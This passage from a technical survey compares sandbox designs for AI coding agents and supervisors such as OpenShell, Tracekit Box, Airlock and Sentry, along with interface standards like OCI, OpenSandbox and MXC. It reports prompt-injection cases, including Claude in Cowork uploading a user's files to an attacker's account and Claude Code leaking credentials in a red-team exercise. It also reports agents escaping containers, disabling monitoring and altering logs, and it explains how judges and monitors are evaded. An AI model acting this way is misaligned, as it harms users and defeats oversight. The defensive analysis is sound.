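According to InfoQ (2026), Cloudflare uses containers and lighter JavaScript sandboxes, Google uses gVisor, Microsoft uses virtual machines based on Hyper-V, and AWS uses Firecracker. In June 2026 AWS introduced Lambda MicroVMs for code written by users or by AI (AWS, 2026). They can keep their memory and disk for up to eight hours and pause when idle. AgentCore, AWS's separate service for hosting agents, gives each session its own microVM and destroys it afterwards, so nothing in its memory carries over to another user's session.

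An attacker who escapes a container in one of these microVMs would need a second flaw, in the virtual machine's boundary, to get out of the microVM. Firecracker's 2026 vulnerabilities show that such flaws occur, so InfoQ's conclusion that a container escape cannot reach the host or another session is too strong.

AWS has since made the choice simpler for Kubernetes users. Its Nitro Sandboxes run each chosen pod in its own Firecracker microVM, and an operator selects them by setting one field, RuntimeClass, which is also used to select gVisor. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) also lists the drawbacks. The sandboxes get no direct access to GPUs, a machine can run at most five per virtual processor, and machines whose cores each run two threads lose half their computing capacity. Without direct GPU access, the sandboxes could not support an agent that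 trains models.

### MicroVMs on a developer's Mac

SideKernel, which Prasakis built and described in October 2026, runs coding agents in a microVM on a Mac. Its monitor uses Apple's Virtualization framework, macOS's built-in support for virtual machines. The guest has a reduced Linux kernel from the Kata project and an Ubuntu file system. SideKernel fixes the exact version of each by its cryptographic hash. When a developer types `sidekernel` in a project folder, a new microVM starts with that folder shared into it. Packages that the agent installs disappear when the session ends unless the developer saves them.

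SideKernel shares the project folder automatically, which is convenient but lets the agent change or delete anything in it. Prasakis accepts this risk, reasoning that users expect a coding agent to edit the folder they started it in. The agent can't access any other file on the Mac unless the user approves a request for that file.

Network control is cruder. A switch blocks all outside traffic except the connection to Anthropic's model, and users cannot yet allow other addresses. In the repository example, the package manager would work only with the switch off, which would let it contact any server. Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source competitor, lets users list permitted addresses.

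Prasakis compared five such products on 23 practical tasks, chosen from complaints in the user survey. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each completed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each completed 12. Prasakis developed SideKernel and was the only tester, and the tasks favour what it was designed to do, such as pasting images into Claude Code. The tasks measure convenience rather than speed or resistance to attack. Nobody has yet formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

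Two of the failures would matter for a common interface. None of the five products notified programs in the guest when a file in the shared folder changed on the Mac, so a test runner that waits for edits might never start. In two products, file permissions did not carry over between the Mac and the guest, which can stop a script from running. A specification that required only that the sandbox can share a folder would allow all of these differences.

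A Linux guest also cannot build or test a native Mac application. For that work, developers would need a macOS virtual machine, which takes more memory and disk, or Seatbelt on the Mac itself.

### A sandbox without an operating system

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. Web browsers have run it since 2017, and separate engines such as Wasmtime run it on servers. Developers compile code in languages such as C or Rust into a WebAssembly module, which contains bytecode, simple instructions for an imaginary processor. The engine translates these into instructions for the real processor.

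Before running a module, the engine validates it by checking that every instruction will receive values of the right types, that every jump leads to a marked point in the same function, and that every function the code refers to exists. The engine also keeps return addresses outside the memory the module can write to, so the module cannot overwrite one to jump into the middle of other code, as attackers often do with native programs.

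The module keeps its data in linear memory, an array of bytes numbered from zero. If the memory holds *m* bytes, a read or write of *n* bytes starting at position *a* is valid only if *a* + *n* ≤ *m*. Otherwise the engine stops the module. Many engines make this check add almost no running time by placing a large range of forbidden addresses after the memory, so that the processor catches most out-of-bounds accesses. The check protects the engine and other modules, but a badly written C program can still corrupt its own data inside the array.

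WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file, making a network connection or reading the clock. A module lists the outside functions it needs, called imports, and the program that loads the module decides what to supply. With no imports, a module can only compute on the data it receives. It can still run forever, so the operator needs to limit its running time and memory.

The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) defines a common set of imports for tasks such as reading files. It uses a capability model, in which a program can use a resource only through a handle it has been given. To let a tool read `package.json`, for example, the operator gives its module a handle to the repository folder, and the module requests the file by its path relative to that handle. The engine checks that the path stays inside the folder, then opens the file through the host's kernel. Without a handle to the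 developer's home folder, the module has no way to refer to the files there. An ordinary Linux process, by contrast, can try to open any path, and the kernel has to block the ones it isn't permitted to access.

This isolation depends on the engine working correctly. If its compiler wrongly removed a bounds check, a module could read or write the memory of the engine and of any other module in the same process. Imported functions also run outside the sandbox, with the engine's privileges. If an operator supplied a function that runs arbitrary shell commands, the module would still pass validation but would no longer be isolated.

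### Why the repository task fits WebAssembly poorly

Git, package managers and test runners are normally native Linux programs, so someone would have to compile each one and its libraries for WebAssembly. Some language interpreters already have WebAssembly versions, so simple Python scripts can run. Starting other programs is harder, because WASI has no standard function for creating a process. A package manager that calls a compiler, or a test runner that starts a web server, would need changes to its code.

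Nobody can make those changes in advance for every package an agent might install. Many packages contain native code or run scripts that expect a shell. Agache and colleagues report that AWS similarly rejected language-level sandboxes for Lambda because its customers bring programs of every kind. Of the 22 sandboxes Prasakis lists, only Capsule uses WebAssembly for isolation, and it has no interactive shell for a coding agent.

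A single agent tool is a much better fit for WebAssembly. A tool that reads `package.json` and lists outdated dependencies needs one file and perhaps a copy of a version database. Its developer can compile it once, and the operator can give it a read-only handle and no network access. The agent's shell could still run in a microVM. This arrangement would limit each tool to the few resources it needs, which a microVM alone does not do for programs inside the same guest.

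### Why there is no single ranking

Any of the four kinds of isolation could meet the requirement that code in the sandbox, including every program it starts, can use only the host resources the operator has listed in advance. The last row of the table shows what the list would contain for each kind. The requirement sets a minimum standard for what a sandbox allows when it is working, but does not measure how hard the sandbox is to break.

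| | Containers | gVisor | MicroVMs | WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sandboxes share | The host's kernel, which programs call directly | The host's kernel, which the Sentry calls for them | The host's kernel, including KVM, behind the virtual machine boundary | The host's kernel and often the engine's process |
| What must work correctly | The kernel, the runtime and their configuration | The Sentry, the Gofer and the parts of the host's kernel they use | The processor, KVM, the monitor and the host's kernel | The engine, its compiler, every imported function and the host's kernel |
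| Compatibility | Nearly all Linux programs | Most Linux programs, with some gaps | Nearly all Linux programs, if the machine supports virtualisation | Only programs compiled for it, with no standard way to start others |
| Start time | About 0.6 seconds for a Docker container in one test | About 0.7 seconds in the same test | Under 125 milliseconds to the guest's first program (Firecracker) | Often under a millisecond, once compiled |
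| What the operator's list contains | Host folders, networks and devices | Host folders, networks, devices and host sockets | Virtual devices, shared folders and network connections | Imported functions and handles |

The start times can't be ranked against each other, because the container and gVisor figures include work by the container tools that the Firecracker figure leaves out. Security is even harder to rank. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but declines to rank microVMs against Seatbelt, because the answer depends on the attacker. A microVM is a good choice against an install script that carries a Linux kernel exploit. But if the concern is a tool reading files it shouldn't, a WebAssembly module with one handle may be safer than a microVM with access to the whole project folder.

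*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali et al., 2020) places containers, gVisor and Firecracker on a spectrum by how much work each moves out of the host's kernel. When the study traced which kernel code ran, both gVisor and Firecracker caused the host's kernel to execute more of its code than ordinary Linux programs did. Running more code does not by itself make a system easier to attack, because a guest may have little control over how that code runs. But the result means that a standard could not rate isolation by counting lines of kernel code.

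Operators can also combine the designs, as Kata does by running containers inside virtual machines. A system that graded products by technology would be hard to apply to these combinations, and it could rate a carelessly configured microVM above a WebAssembly tool with almost no access.

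## Controlling files, networks and credentials from outside the agent

An agent can do serious damage without breaking out of its sandbox, because useful work requires some access to files, websites and accounts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a case in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine and could reach only approved internet addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own API, which programs use to access its models. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. In Anthropic's view, the sandbox had "worked perfectly", because all the data went to an approved address.

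Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on the list as permission to use everything the address offers, though it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. In this case, that permission included uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic's engineers fixed the flaw with a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and can block some of it. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's API only if the request carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works.

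A container or virtual machine cannot distinguish between Anthropic accounts, but a supervisor can, and it can also hold the agent's credentials. Microsoft also moved control out of the agent after spending a year running Azure SRE Agent, which has access to live cloud systems. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) explains that Microsoft still uses narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval, but assumes that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing and could bypass any control it can reach.

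### How OpenShell handles a request

OpenShell, an open-source system from the chip company NVIDIA, runs existing agents, such as Claude Code, in sandboxes and controls what they can use. NVIDIA (2026) lists a gateway, a supervisor, a sandbox and a policy prover as its four main parts. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a research design that builds on OpenShell, also describes a broker inside the sandbox and a driver that sets everything up. The repository task can show what each part does, if the developer also wants the agent to push its changes to GitHub, a code-hosting service.

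The developer starts at the gateway, the only part that users deal with directly, and supplies a policy and any credentials the agent may use. The policy lists the permitted file paths and network destinations, and OpenShell refuses all other connections. A sample policy from NVIDIA, which nearly fits the task, lets git reach GitHub and lets two Python package tools reach Python's package servers, but the agent's own program can reach neither unless the policy lists it too. The policy prover can then check mathematically that the permissions stay within limits set by the organisation. This stops a team from granting its agent too much access, though somebody still has to choose sensible limits.

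Next, the driver starts the sandbox and its supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers. It also blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor.

Inside the sandbox, the broker, a small program without special privileges, starts the agent as its child process. It uses Landlock to limit which files the agent can open, and seccomp to catch every system call that deals with network connections.

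When git tries to connect to GitHub, the broker catches the call and forwards it to the supervisor, which checks the destination against the policy. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor opens it from outside the sandbox and adds the GitHub credential, so the agent can use the credential without holding it. The supervisor relays the data in both directions and keeps a log.

OpenShell can also allow only a particular program to connect to a destination. According to NVIDIA, it uses the kernel to identify the program file making the connection and computes a cryptographic hash of that file on first use. If someone replaces git with another program while the sandbox is running, the hash no longer matches and OpenShell refuses the connection. If only git is allowed to connect to GitHub, an install script can't contact GitHub directly, but it may still be able to run the real git.

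OpenShell lets operators change the network rules while an agent is working, for example to add a package server they forgot. Changing the file rules requires destroying the sandbox and creating a new one, according to NVIDIA. OpenShell treats calls to AI models as a separate category and can redirect them to a model the organisation has approved.

The network limits are harder to defeat than the file limits. An agent that took over the broker would still have no route out except through the supervisor. The file limits depend on the kernel beneath the sandbox, so an agent that took over that kernel could ignore them.

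### Signed decisions in Tracekit Box

A supervisor's log is useful only if people can trust it. Ghosh points out that sandboxes usually keep their logs on the same machine, under the control of the operator whose conduct is in question. Tracekit Box therefore adds a signer, a separate program that allows or refuses each request and signs a record of the decision. At the end of a job, the operator can export all the records as one file, which anyone can check offline for later changes.

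The agent's microVM has no network card. It can reach the outside only through a few channels to a program on the host, one of which carries outgoing connections. The host looks up internet names itself, so the agent cannot hide data in those lookups. It refuses connections to private networks and to the cloud services that hand out machine credentials, even if they are on the operator's list of allowed addresses. If the agent requests any other unlisted address, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it.

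Secrets stay on the host, and the agent has only a placeholder for each one. The host's proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value in only one field of a request, and only if the request is going to a service that the operator has linked to that secret. In traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the secret anywhere else and removes it from replies. If Box cannot record something it is required to record, it stops the microVM.

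Ghosh reports 13 successful end-to-end checks, including one in which the proxy blocked a secret in the wrong field. Tests with malformed input found nine flaws, all since fixed. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, 46 of them decisions. The results show that the features work as described, but they provide little evidence of how well Box would withstand a capable agent trying to bypass it.

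The records also have gaps. Box does not log every program that starts inside the microVM, and on an encrypted connection to a service with no linked secret, the proxy can read little more than the server's name. A harmful job can still have a validly signed record, because the signature proves only that the record is intact. In the simplest set-up, the signer runs under the same user account as other programs on the host, any of which could access its signing key. Box's design also assumes that the operator is trustworthy, so a customer who does not trust the operator would want the signer, or a witness to its records, on another machine.

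### What a connection doesn't reveal about its purpose

A signed record can show that an agent connected to GitHub, but not why. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026), which presents a safety layer for agents on developers' own machines, raises this as an objection to relying on isolation alone. Containers and virtual machines restrict the environment, but they are not designed to judge whether a particular command, file or destination suits the user's task, so an agent in a well-built container can still run the wrong command.

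AgentWall checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or requests the user's approval. Aravind tested it on 14 calls, such as reading a private key or deleting a database table, and it made the expected decision on 13. In the remaining case, it blocked the deletion of a temporary folder instead of requesting approval, because a rule against wiping the whole disk also matched the start of the folder's path. The checks took about 0.2 milliseconds on average.

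The fourteen direct requests that AgentWall's developer chose as tests reveal little about how it would handle a disguised request. Its rules cover the type of action, the path, the command pattern and the destination. These details are closer to the agent's intentions than a network packet is, but they don't include the user's instructions. The rules therefore can't take into account that the user asked the agent to delete a temporary folder, for example.

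Rules of this kind are not enough to judge purpose properly, and the available methods are all imperfect. People can judge purpose, but Claude Code's users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as they saw more prompts. Another model can also judge purpose. Claude Code's auto mode, which automates approvals, catches about 83 per cent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. However, according to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, attackers routinely get past model-based judges with persuasion or ordinary-looking work.

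A third method, information-flow control, labels data and tracks the labels as the data moves. If the agent reads a confidential file, anything it produces from that file is also labeled confidential, and the system blocks it from being sent to a public address. This method doesn't require guessing the agent's intentions, but it works only if trusted software handles every relevant action.

Aravind describes AgentWall's rules and the boundary as complementary. Abdollahi and colleagues likewise regard information-flow checks as an addition to a boundary. If a purpose check gives the wrong result, the boundary still limits the damage. Without a boundary, a script can often bypass the purpose check, as in the ActPlane tests.

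In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that resembled routine set-up work but also told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking its actions against what the user appeared to want would not have revealed a conflict, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that hid the credentials file or blocked the outside address would have prevented the leak regardless of anyone's intentions.

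### A permitted push that leaks a password

The opposite case is harder for a boundary to handle. Suppose a planted instruction leads the agent to copy a database password from one of the repository's settings files into a source file. The agent then pushes the change to the project's public repository. This is hard to block because the developer asked for a push, and the agent used the approved program, git, to reach an approved destination, GitHub.

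With the sample policy, OpenShell would let the push through. The supervisor would add the GitHub credential, and its log would show an ordinary connection to GitHub. NVIDIA warns that every permitted destination could be used to leak data.

Tracekit Box would handle the task differently because it never copies the repository's git data into the microVM. The agent returns its changes as a patch (a list of edits), and the signer approves or rejects each file before Box writes it to the developer's copy. Box also leaves out files that commonly hold credentials, such as those with names starting with `.env`. This would have kept a password in one of those files from reaching the agent, but a password in an ordinary settings file would still have reached it and could come back in the patch unless somebody noticed it.

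AgentWall could request approval for `git push`, but the command does not contain the password, which an earlier step added to the repository. A user who has approved dozens of prompts would probably approve this one too. A program that searches each commit for passwords has a better chance of catching it, although it can miss a password in an unfamiliar or altered form.

Information-flow control addresses the leak most directly, since the password's label would carry over to the source file. But if an install script, rather than the agent, copied the password, a system that labels only the results of the agent's tool calls would have no record of the copy. Tracking the password through the script would require a lower layer that monitors every file access.

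Aravind's objection holds for this push, since no control based only on the program and the destination can detect the leak. Two low-level measures would still have limited it. First, the operator could have kept the real password out of the sandbox and given the tests a temporary database with its own password. Second, the supervisor could have used a GitHub token with write access to only one repository and rejected all other tokens, much as Anthropic's proxy does. The agent could then have leaked only what was in its sandbox, and only to that repository.

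Neither measure would help if the source code itself were the secret and the repository were public. But a standard could require both without defining a suspicious push. The purpose check above the boundary assesses whether a particular change belongs in a particular repository.

### Tools that act outside the sandbox

Many projects have their hosting service run tests after every push, so the service's computers may run the agent's code with credentials and network access that the developer's sandbox doesn't control. The supervisor handles only the push request that triggers the tests.

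Many agents reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. The program that offers a tool is called an MCP server. Anthropic distinguishes between a tool on the user's machine, whose code someone can read and pin to one version, and a remote tool, whose provider can change its behaviour at any time after the user approves it. Anthropic reviews the tools in its own directory and advises people to try any others on fake data first.

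A local tool may also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated. Some also needed to work with databases on the user's computer. Administrators now decide which servers to allow, as they would with any other software. The virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs, but not these tools.

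The supervisor can control which tools the agent calls and with what authority. An agent with read-only access to a database, for example, cannot delete records through a hosted tool, even if the tool or the agent misbehaves. The supervisor can also inspect a tool's answer before it reaches the model. But the supervisor cannot control what the service does with data it has already received. Ghosh describes a package server that fetches files on a caller's behalf and could pass the caller's data to someone else.

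A standard for sandboxes can't guarantee that an agent's effects stay inside the sandbox. It could require operators to list every outside tool and the permissions attached to each credential. The provider of a hosted tool would have to isolate its own systems, and the same standard could apply to those systems.

### What running the supervisor on the same host requires

A supervisor offers no protection if the agent can take it over. Abdollahi and colleagues report that agents escaped both containers and virtual machines in 2026, and that audits found some had also disabled monitoring or altered logs. The July 2026 break-in harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in how the sandbox was set up. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

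The cheapest arrangement is to run the agent and the supervisor on one host with a shared kernel. An earlier description in NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* placed a supervisor inside every sandbox. By October 2026, NVIDIA was describing the supervisor as completely separate from the sandbox when running. Buyers could have meant either arrangement by "OpenShell", so a standard would have to specify where the supervisor runs.

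Putting the supervisor in its own container makes it harder for the agent to interfere with than if it ran as a neighbouring process. The separation also slows communication only slightly. When Abdollahi and colleagues put two communicating programs in separate containers, their data rate stayed within 13 per cent of the rate without containers. But the two containers still share a kernel, and an agent that took over the kernel would also control the supervisor, its credentials and its log.

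### Using a separate virtual machine

Running the agent in a virtual machine separates it from the supervisor, which can run on the host, as in Tracekit Box, or in a second virtual machine. Either way, the separation depends on the processor, the hypervisor and the host's kernel working correctly, and whoever administers the host can read the credentials.

The limits also need to be outside the virtual machine the agent runs in. Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms, and only two would still work if an agent gained full control of the virtual machine. The virtual machine's own kernel enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal because the outer two provide most of the isolation. The proxy that checks for the right token runs inside the virtual machine, since Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. An agent that controlled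 the virtual machine could therefore probably tamper with the proxy.

Running Cowork's agent in a virtual machine also caused practical problems. In the first version, the agent's whole loop ran in the virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It reports that the change had minimal effect on security, though the framework now runs on the user's own machine and so has to handle the model's output safely. The virtual machine also kept out the monitoring software that companies install on employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's logs afterwards but can't use them to monitor the agent live.

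### Two confidential virtual machines in Airlock

A confidential virtual machine is one whose memory the processor protects from the host and its hypervisor. Airlock, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft described in November 2026, uses two of them. The agent, its tools and OpenShell's broker run in one, and the supervisor and gateway run in the other.

The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. It exchanges data with the outside only through a socket device and a file-system device, both supplied by the supervisor's machine. If the test runner opens `package.json` and the file is not already in memory, the request goes to the supervisor's machine, which checks the file policy and reads the disk. Network connections take a similar path, and the agent has fake credentials that the supervisor replaces with real ones. Because the supervisor's machine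 enforces the file policy, the policy holds even if the agent controls its own kernel, unlike OpenShell's Landlock rules.

Airlock also sends its log to an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The supervisor does not open a new encrypted web connection until the service has stored a record of it. File accesses proceed without waiting for a record to be stored, and their records reach the service within a few seconds.

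Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls everything in the agent's machine, including the kernel, and that the host and its hypervisor may be helping the attacker. They trust the processor, its firmware (including code they added themselves) and everything in the supervisor's machine. The supervisor's machine runs a full Linux kernel, but the agent can reach it only through two devices, not the whole system-call interface. They also rely on the user to choose a sensible policy. An outsider can check both machines through remote attestation, which provides signed evidence of the software each one started with.

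On these assumptions, Airlock promises the following:

- The file and network policies stay in force after the agent has taken over its machine.
- The agent cannot read the real credentials, and the supervisor uses them only for requests that the policy allows.
- The host cannot read or alter the data passing between the two machines.
- The agent cannot alter the log, and entries already stored outside survive even if the supervisor's machine later falls.

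If the agent somehow found a network route around the supervisor, it still would not have the user's credentials.

Airlock does not cover physical attacks or flaws in the processor and firmware. The host can still refuse to run either machine. Some hidden channels remain, such as signals in the timing of an agent's actions, and data on the disk needs separate protection. Airlock also does not cover misuse of services that the policy allows, so the push containing the password would still succeed.

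### What Airlock costs

Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock on a small development board that imitates the necessary Arm technology in software, because no commercial processor with that technology was available. They gave an agent 12 tasks and ran each six times with ordinary OpenShell in a single confidential virtual machine, then six times with Airlock.

| | OpenShell in one machine | Airlock | Airlock with the outside log |
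|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 95.0 seconds |

Airlock added about 7 per cent to total running time without the outside log and about 11 per cent with it. Local commands, file access and the agent's own processing took a third longer, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, but the total rose by less because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The outside log delayed each new encrypted connection by about a quarter of a second.

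Airlock slowed most disk operations by at most 14 per cent, but small writes that had to reach the disk immediately took 2.5 times as long. Data moved between the agent and the supervisor at less than half the usual rate. Even the slowest transfer rate, 4.1 gigabits a second, was faster than the board's network card, so the channel need not limit large downloads.

These figures are rough, partly because agents choose different steps each time. On disk-heavy tasks, Airlock was 4 per cent faster overall because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Some of the slowdown may also come from the agent having three of the board's processor cores in the ordinary set-up but only two in Airlock, where the supervisor needed the third. The comparison already used a confidential virtual machine, so the figures exclude any overhead from that protection itself. The researchers expect proper hardware to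 reduce the overhead.

### A supervisor on separate hardware

NVIDIA takes the separation further with Sentry, which runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a network device with its own processors. NVIDIA (2026) presents Sentry and OpenShell as parts of one platform, with OpenShell on the server's main processor.

In this design, which NVIDIA (2026) describes in more detail, the device is on the server's only path to the AI model. Sentry's gateway is built on Envoy, an open-source proxy, and inspects traffic to and from the agent. Sentry also looks for signs of attack or misbehaviour by reading the memory of the agent's container or microVM, a technique called memory introspection. The agent does not have to report its own actions. NVIDIA says containing a threat takes milliseconds.

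Controlling an agent's connection to the model is useful because the agent cannot choose its next action without the model. However, cutting the connection doesn't stop programs the agent has already started. For example, a test runner could go on deleting files on a local disk without sending anything through the network device. NVIDIA therefore calls software boundaries "essential" and uses Sentry as a safeguard in addition to OpenShell.

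Operators who rely on Sentry have to trust the device's hardware, firmware and software, as well as the wiring and configuration that make it the only route out. A second network card left enabled by mistake would open another route. Software that controls the server's kernel may also be able to mislead memory introspection by changing how memory is arranged.

Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a future Airlock could move its file and network checks to such a device as well. The device would then have to prove its identity to the agent's machine and protect the data travelling between them.

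The table shows what each arrangement depends on and what happens in the worst case, when an agent has escaped and controls the host's kernel.

| Where the supervisor runs | What must work correctly | If the agent controls the host's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| On the same host, in its own process or container | The host's kernel, the container runtime and the supervisor | It can take over the supervisor, the credentials and any log on the host |
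| Outside the agent's virtual machine, on the host or in a second virtual machine | The processor, the hypervisor, the host's kernel and the supervisor | The same |
| In a separate confidential virtual machine (Airlock) | The processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine | The policies, credentials and log hold, but the agent can stop the service |
| On separate hardware (Sentry) | The device, its software and its position on the only route out | Control of traffic holds, but local files and programs lose their protection |

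A developer who runs an agent on a personal laptop may reasonably accept either of the first two arrangements, especially if the laptop holds no valuable credentials. A bank that runs agents on a cloud company's servers has more reason to want a supervisor that the host cannot read. All four arrangements would meet a standard that required only a supervisor "outside the agent". To distinguish them, the standard would have to specify which components an attacker could control without the limits failing.

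## Common interfaces for creating sandboxes

An operator can choose between these arrangements only if the software that creates the sandbox lets them request one. Several interface standards cover sandbox creation. Their designers mainly wanted the same program to run unchanged on different systems, so the standards specify the format of a request in detail but leave most of the isolation to whoever runs the machine.

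### Images, bundles and runtimes

The Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry group that Docker and other companies set up in 2015, publishes the specifications that nearly all container tools follow. Its image specification defines a package called an image, which consists of layers (archives of files that a tool unpacks on top of each other), a configuration file with defaults such as the command to run, and a manifest that identifies the layers and configuration file by cryptographic hash. If a developer requests an image by the hash of its manifest, every supplier has to start the repository task with the same copy of git and the same package manager.

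The runtime specification covers what happens after unpacking. It starts from a bundle, which is a folder containing the container's files and a file named `config.json`. This file sets the command, the environment variables, the user account and the folders to mount. On Linux it can also set the namespaces, control groups, capabilities, seccomp filter and AppArmor or SELinux profile. Every runtime has to support five operations:

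- `create` prepares the environment without running the program.
- `start` runs the program.
- `state` returns the container's status and process ID.
- `kill` sends the program a signal, usually to stop it.
- `delete` removes whatever `create` set up.

Almost all the security settings are optional. If `config.json` leaves out a type of namespace, the container uses its runtime's namespace of that type, normally the host's, so a bundle can be valid without specifying any isolation. The file can specify a separate network namespace, but it has no field for the addresses a program may contact. Other tools set those rules, usually between `create` and `start`.

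Under the OCI runtime specification, a runtime that cannot apply a setting must return an error and create nothing. This rule is sound, although gVisor's practice of discarding AppArmor profiles seems to conflict with it. But the specification also requires runtimes to ignore any property they do not recognise, so that old runtimes can read newer files. Existing runtimes would therefore ignore a new security field. If a developer added a line to `config.json` requiring a microVM, today's runc would skip it and start an ordinary container.

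Since version 1.1, published in 2023, a runtime can print a list of the features it supports, and a caller could check that list first. But the list covers only the runtime program, and the machine's kernel may lack some of those features.

### Choosing a runtime in Kubernetes

A Kubernetes cluster can offer several runtimes. An administrator installs them on the machines and creates a RuntimeClass object for each. The object links a name to a handler, which is the label that a machine's container software uses for that runtime. A pod's `runtimeClassName` field specifies which class to use. If the field is not set, the pod runs on the default runtime, usually runc. If the class does not exist or the machine lacks the handler it names, the pod fails instead of falling back to the default.

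The administrator chooses the class's name, so the name doesn't guarantee which runtime a pod will use. A class named `gvisor` could point to runc, by mistake or to save money, and every pod that requested it would start normally.

Agent Sandbox adds a `Sandbox` resource, which wraps a pod's specification and manages the pod as a long-lived workspace with a stable identity and its own storage. In the repository example, the agent could clone the code one day and continue with the same files the next. Isolation still comes from RuntimeClass, and the Agent Sandbox project recommends Kata for anyone who wants a separate kernel.

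The documentation's check for gVisor waits until the sandbox is ready and then prints the pod's `runtimeClassName`, which was set in the original request. Kubernetes does not start a pod without a matching handler, so the check shows that some runtime registered for the class has started, but not that the runtime is gVisor.

### OpenSandbox's two APIs

To run coding agents, a framework mostly needs to obtain a workspace, run commands in it and discard it. The Agentic AI Foundation explains in *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) that many suppliers have their own API for this, so an agent built for one is hard to move to another. OpenSandbox, an open-source project that joined the foundation in October 2026, offers a shared protocol instead. The protocol is a set of specifications in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web interfaces.

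The lifecycle API creates, inspects, pauses, resumes, renews, snapshots and deletes sandboxes. The execution API works inside an existing sandbox. It runs commands and code, changes files, keeps shell sessions open and measures memory and processor use. According to a developer's notes on the project, *OpenSandbox Sandbox Protocol*, the protocol also covers diagnostics and egress.

For the repository task, the framework sends a creation request to the lifecycle server, which validates it and passes it to a backend. The Docker backend creates a container directly, while the Kubernetes backend creates a workload and the resources it needs. Creation happens in the background, so the framework waits until the sandbox is running. It then sends `git clone` to `execd`, a small program inside the sandbox that runs the command and returns the output. The framework installs packages and runs the tests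 the same way. OpenSandbox deletes the sandbox when the work ends or the sandbox reaches its time limit.

According to OpenSandbox's documentation on Mintlify, OpenSandbox adds `execd` when the sandbox starts, so developers can use any existing image unmodified. This means `execd` runs alongside the install scripts, so the execution API is useful for operating a sandbox, but its output is poor evidence of what happened inside. A script that took control of `execd` could report that failed tests had passed, or return false figures for memory use.

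Anyone can write another backend that follows the protocol, and OpenSandbox also works with gVisor and Firecracker. The foundation wants to make it possible to change the runtime without changing the agent. If it succeeds, a supplier could move an agent from a microVM to a plain container, and the agent's developer would have no reason to notice.

### One policy and many backends in MXC

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which reached version 1.0 on October 7, 2026, offers more ways to specify access. A developer declares which files, network destinations and parts of the user interface a program may use, and MXC translates the declaration into the controls of a particular backend. Microsoft's release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may change the website's repository but may only read the production server's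 configuration.

The requests are short. For example, one in CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) runs a command with read access to the current folder, no network egress and a 30-second limit. By default, MXC runs the command with bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS and, on Windows, ProcessContainer, which builds on the operating system's own app sandbox. None of the three gives the program a separate kernel. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) presents microVMs as the option for riskier work under the same policy model, but MXC's microVM backends are still experimental.

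Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, read the source code of the June 2026 preview and described how each of its backends applied a policy. The results differed in ways that a developer could not have guessed from the policy file:

- **Readable files.** The Linux backend started from a read-only view of the host's whole disk. The macOS backend allowed only system folders and the paths in the policy. A policy that listed just the repository would have left the developer's home folder readable on Linux, unless the policy also denied it, but not on a Mac.
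- **Writable files.** Most backends gave the program the real folder. One microVM backend copied the files in and copied them back only after a normal exit, so a test run that exceeded its time limit lost its changes.
- **Network destinations.** Seatbelt cannot filter traffic by host name. When a policy listed permitted hosts, the macOS backend allowed all traffic. On Linux, a proxy applied the list, and programs that ignored the proxy got past it.

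The ProcessContainer backend had three enforcement methods and used the strongest one that the Windows version and the MXC build supported, so specifying the backend did not determine which method was used. The weakest method changed permissions on the host's own files and had to reverse those changes afterwards.

Microsoft has since fixed several of these problems. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's notes from October, the macOS backend now rejects rules about particular hosts, and a program on Linux or macOS that ignores the proxy cannot connect to anything. Anthropic's sandbox tool supports lists of allowed domains on macOS, so the remaining gap comes from MXC's design, not the operating system.

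It is less clear how much protection version 1.0 promises. Microsoft had warned users of the preview that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". According to the notes, the warning was removed the day before the stable release, without any change to a backend. The developer who wrote them recommends treating MXC as a guard against accidents for now, and nobody appears to have published an independent assessment that would settle the matter.

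One such interface can also run on top of another. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs on Windows through MXC, so OpenShell's policy is translated into an MXC policy and then into Windows controls. A rule can lose part of its meaning in each translation.

### WASI's versioned imports

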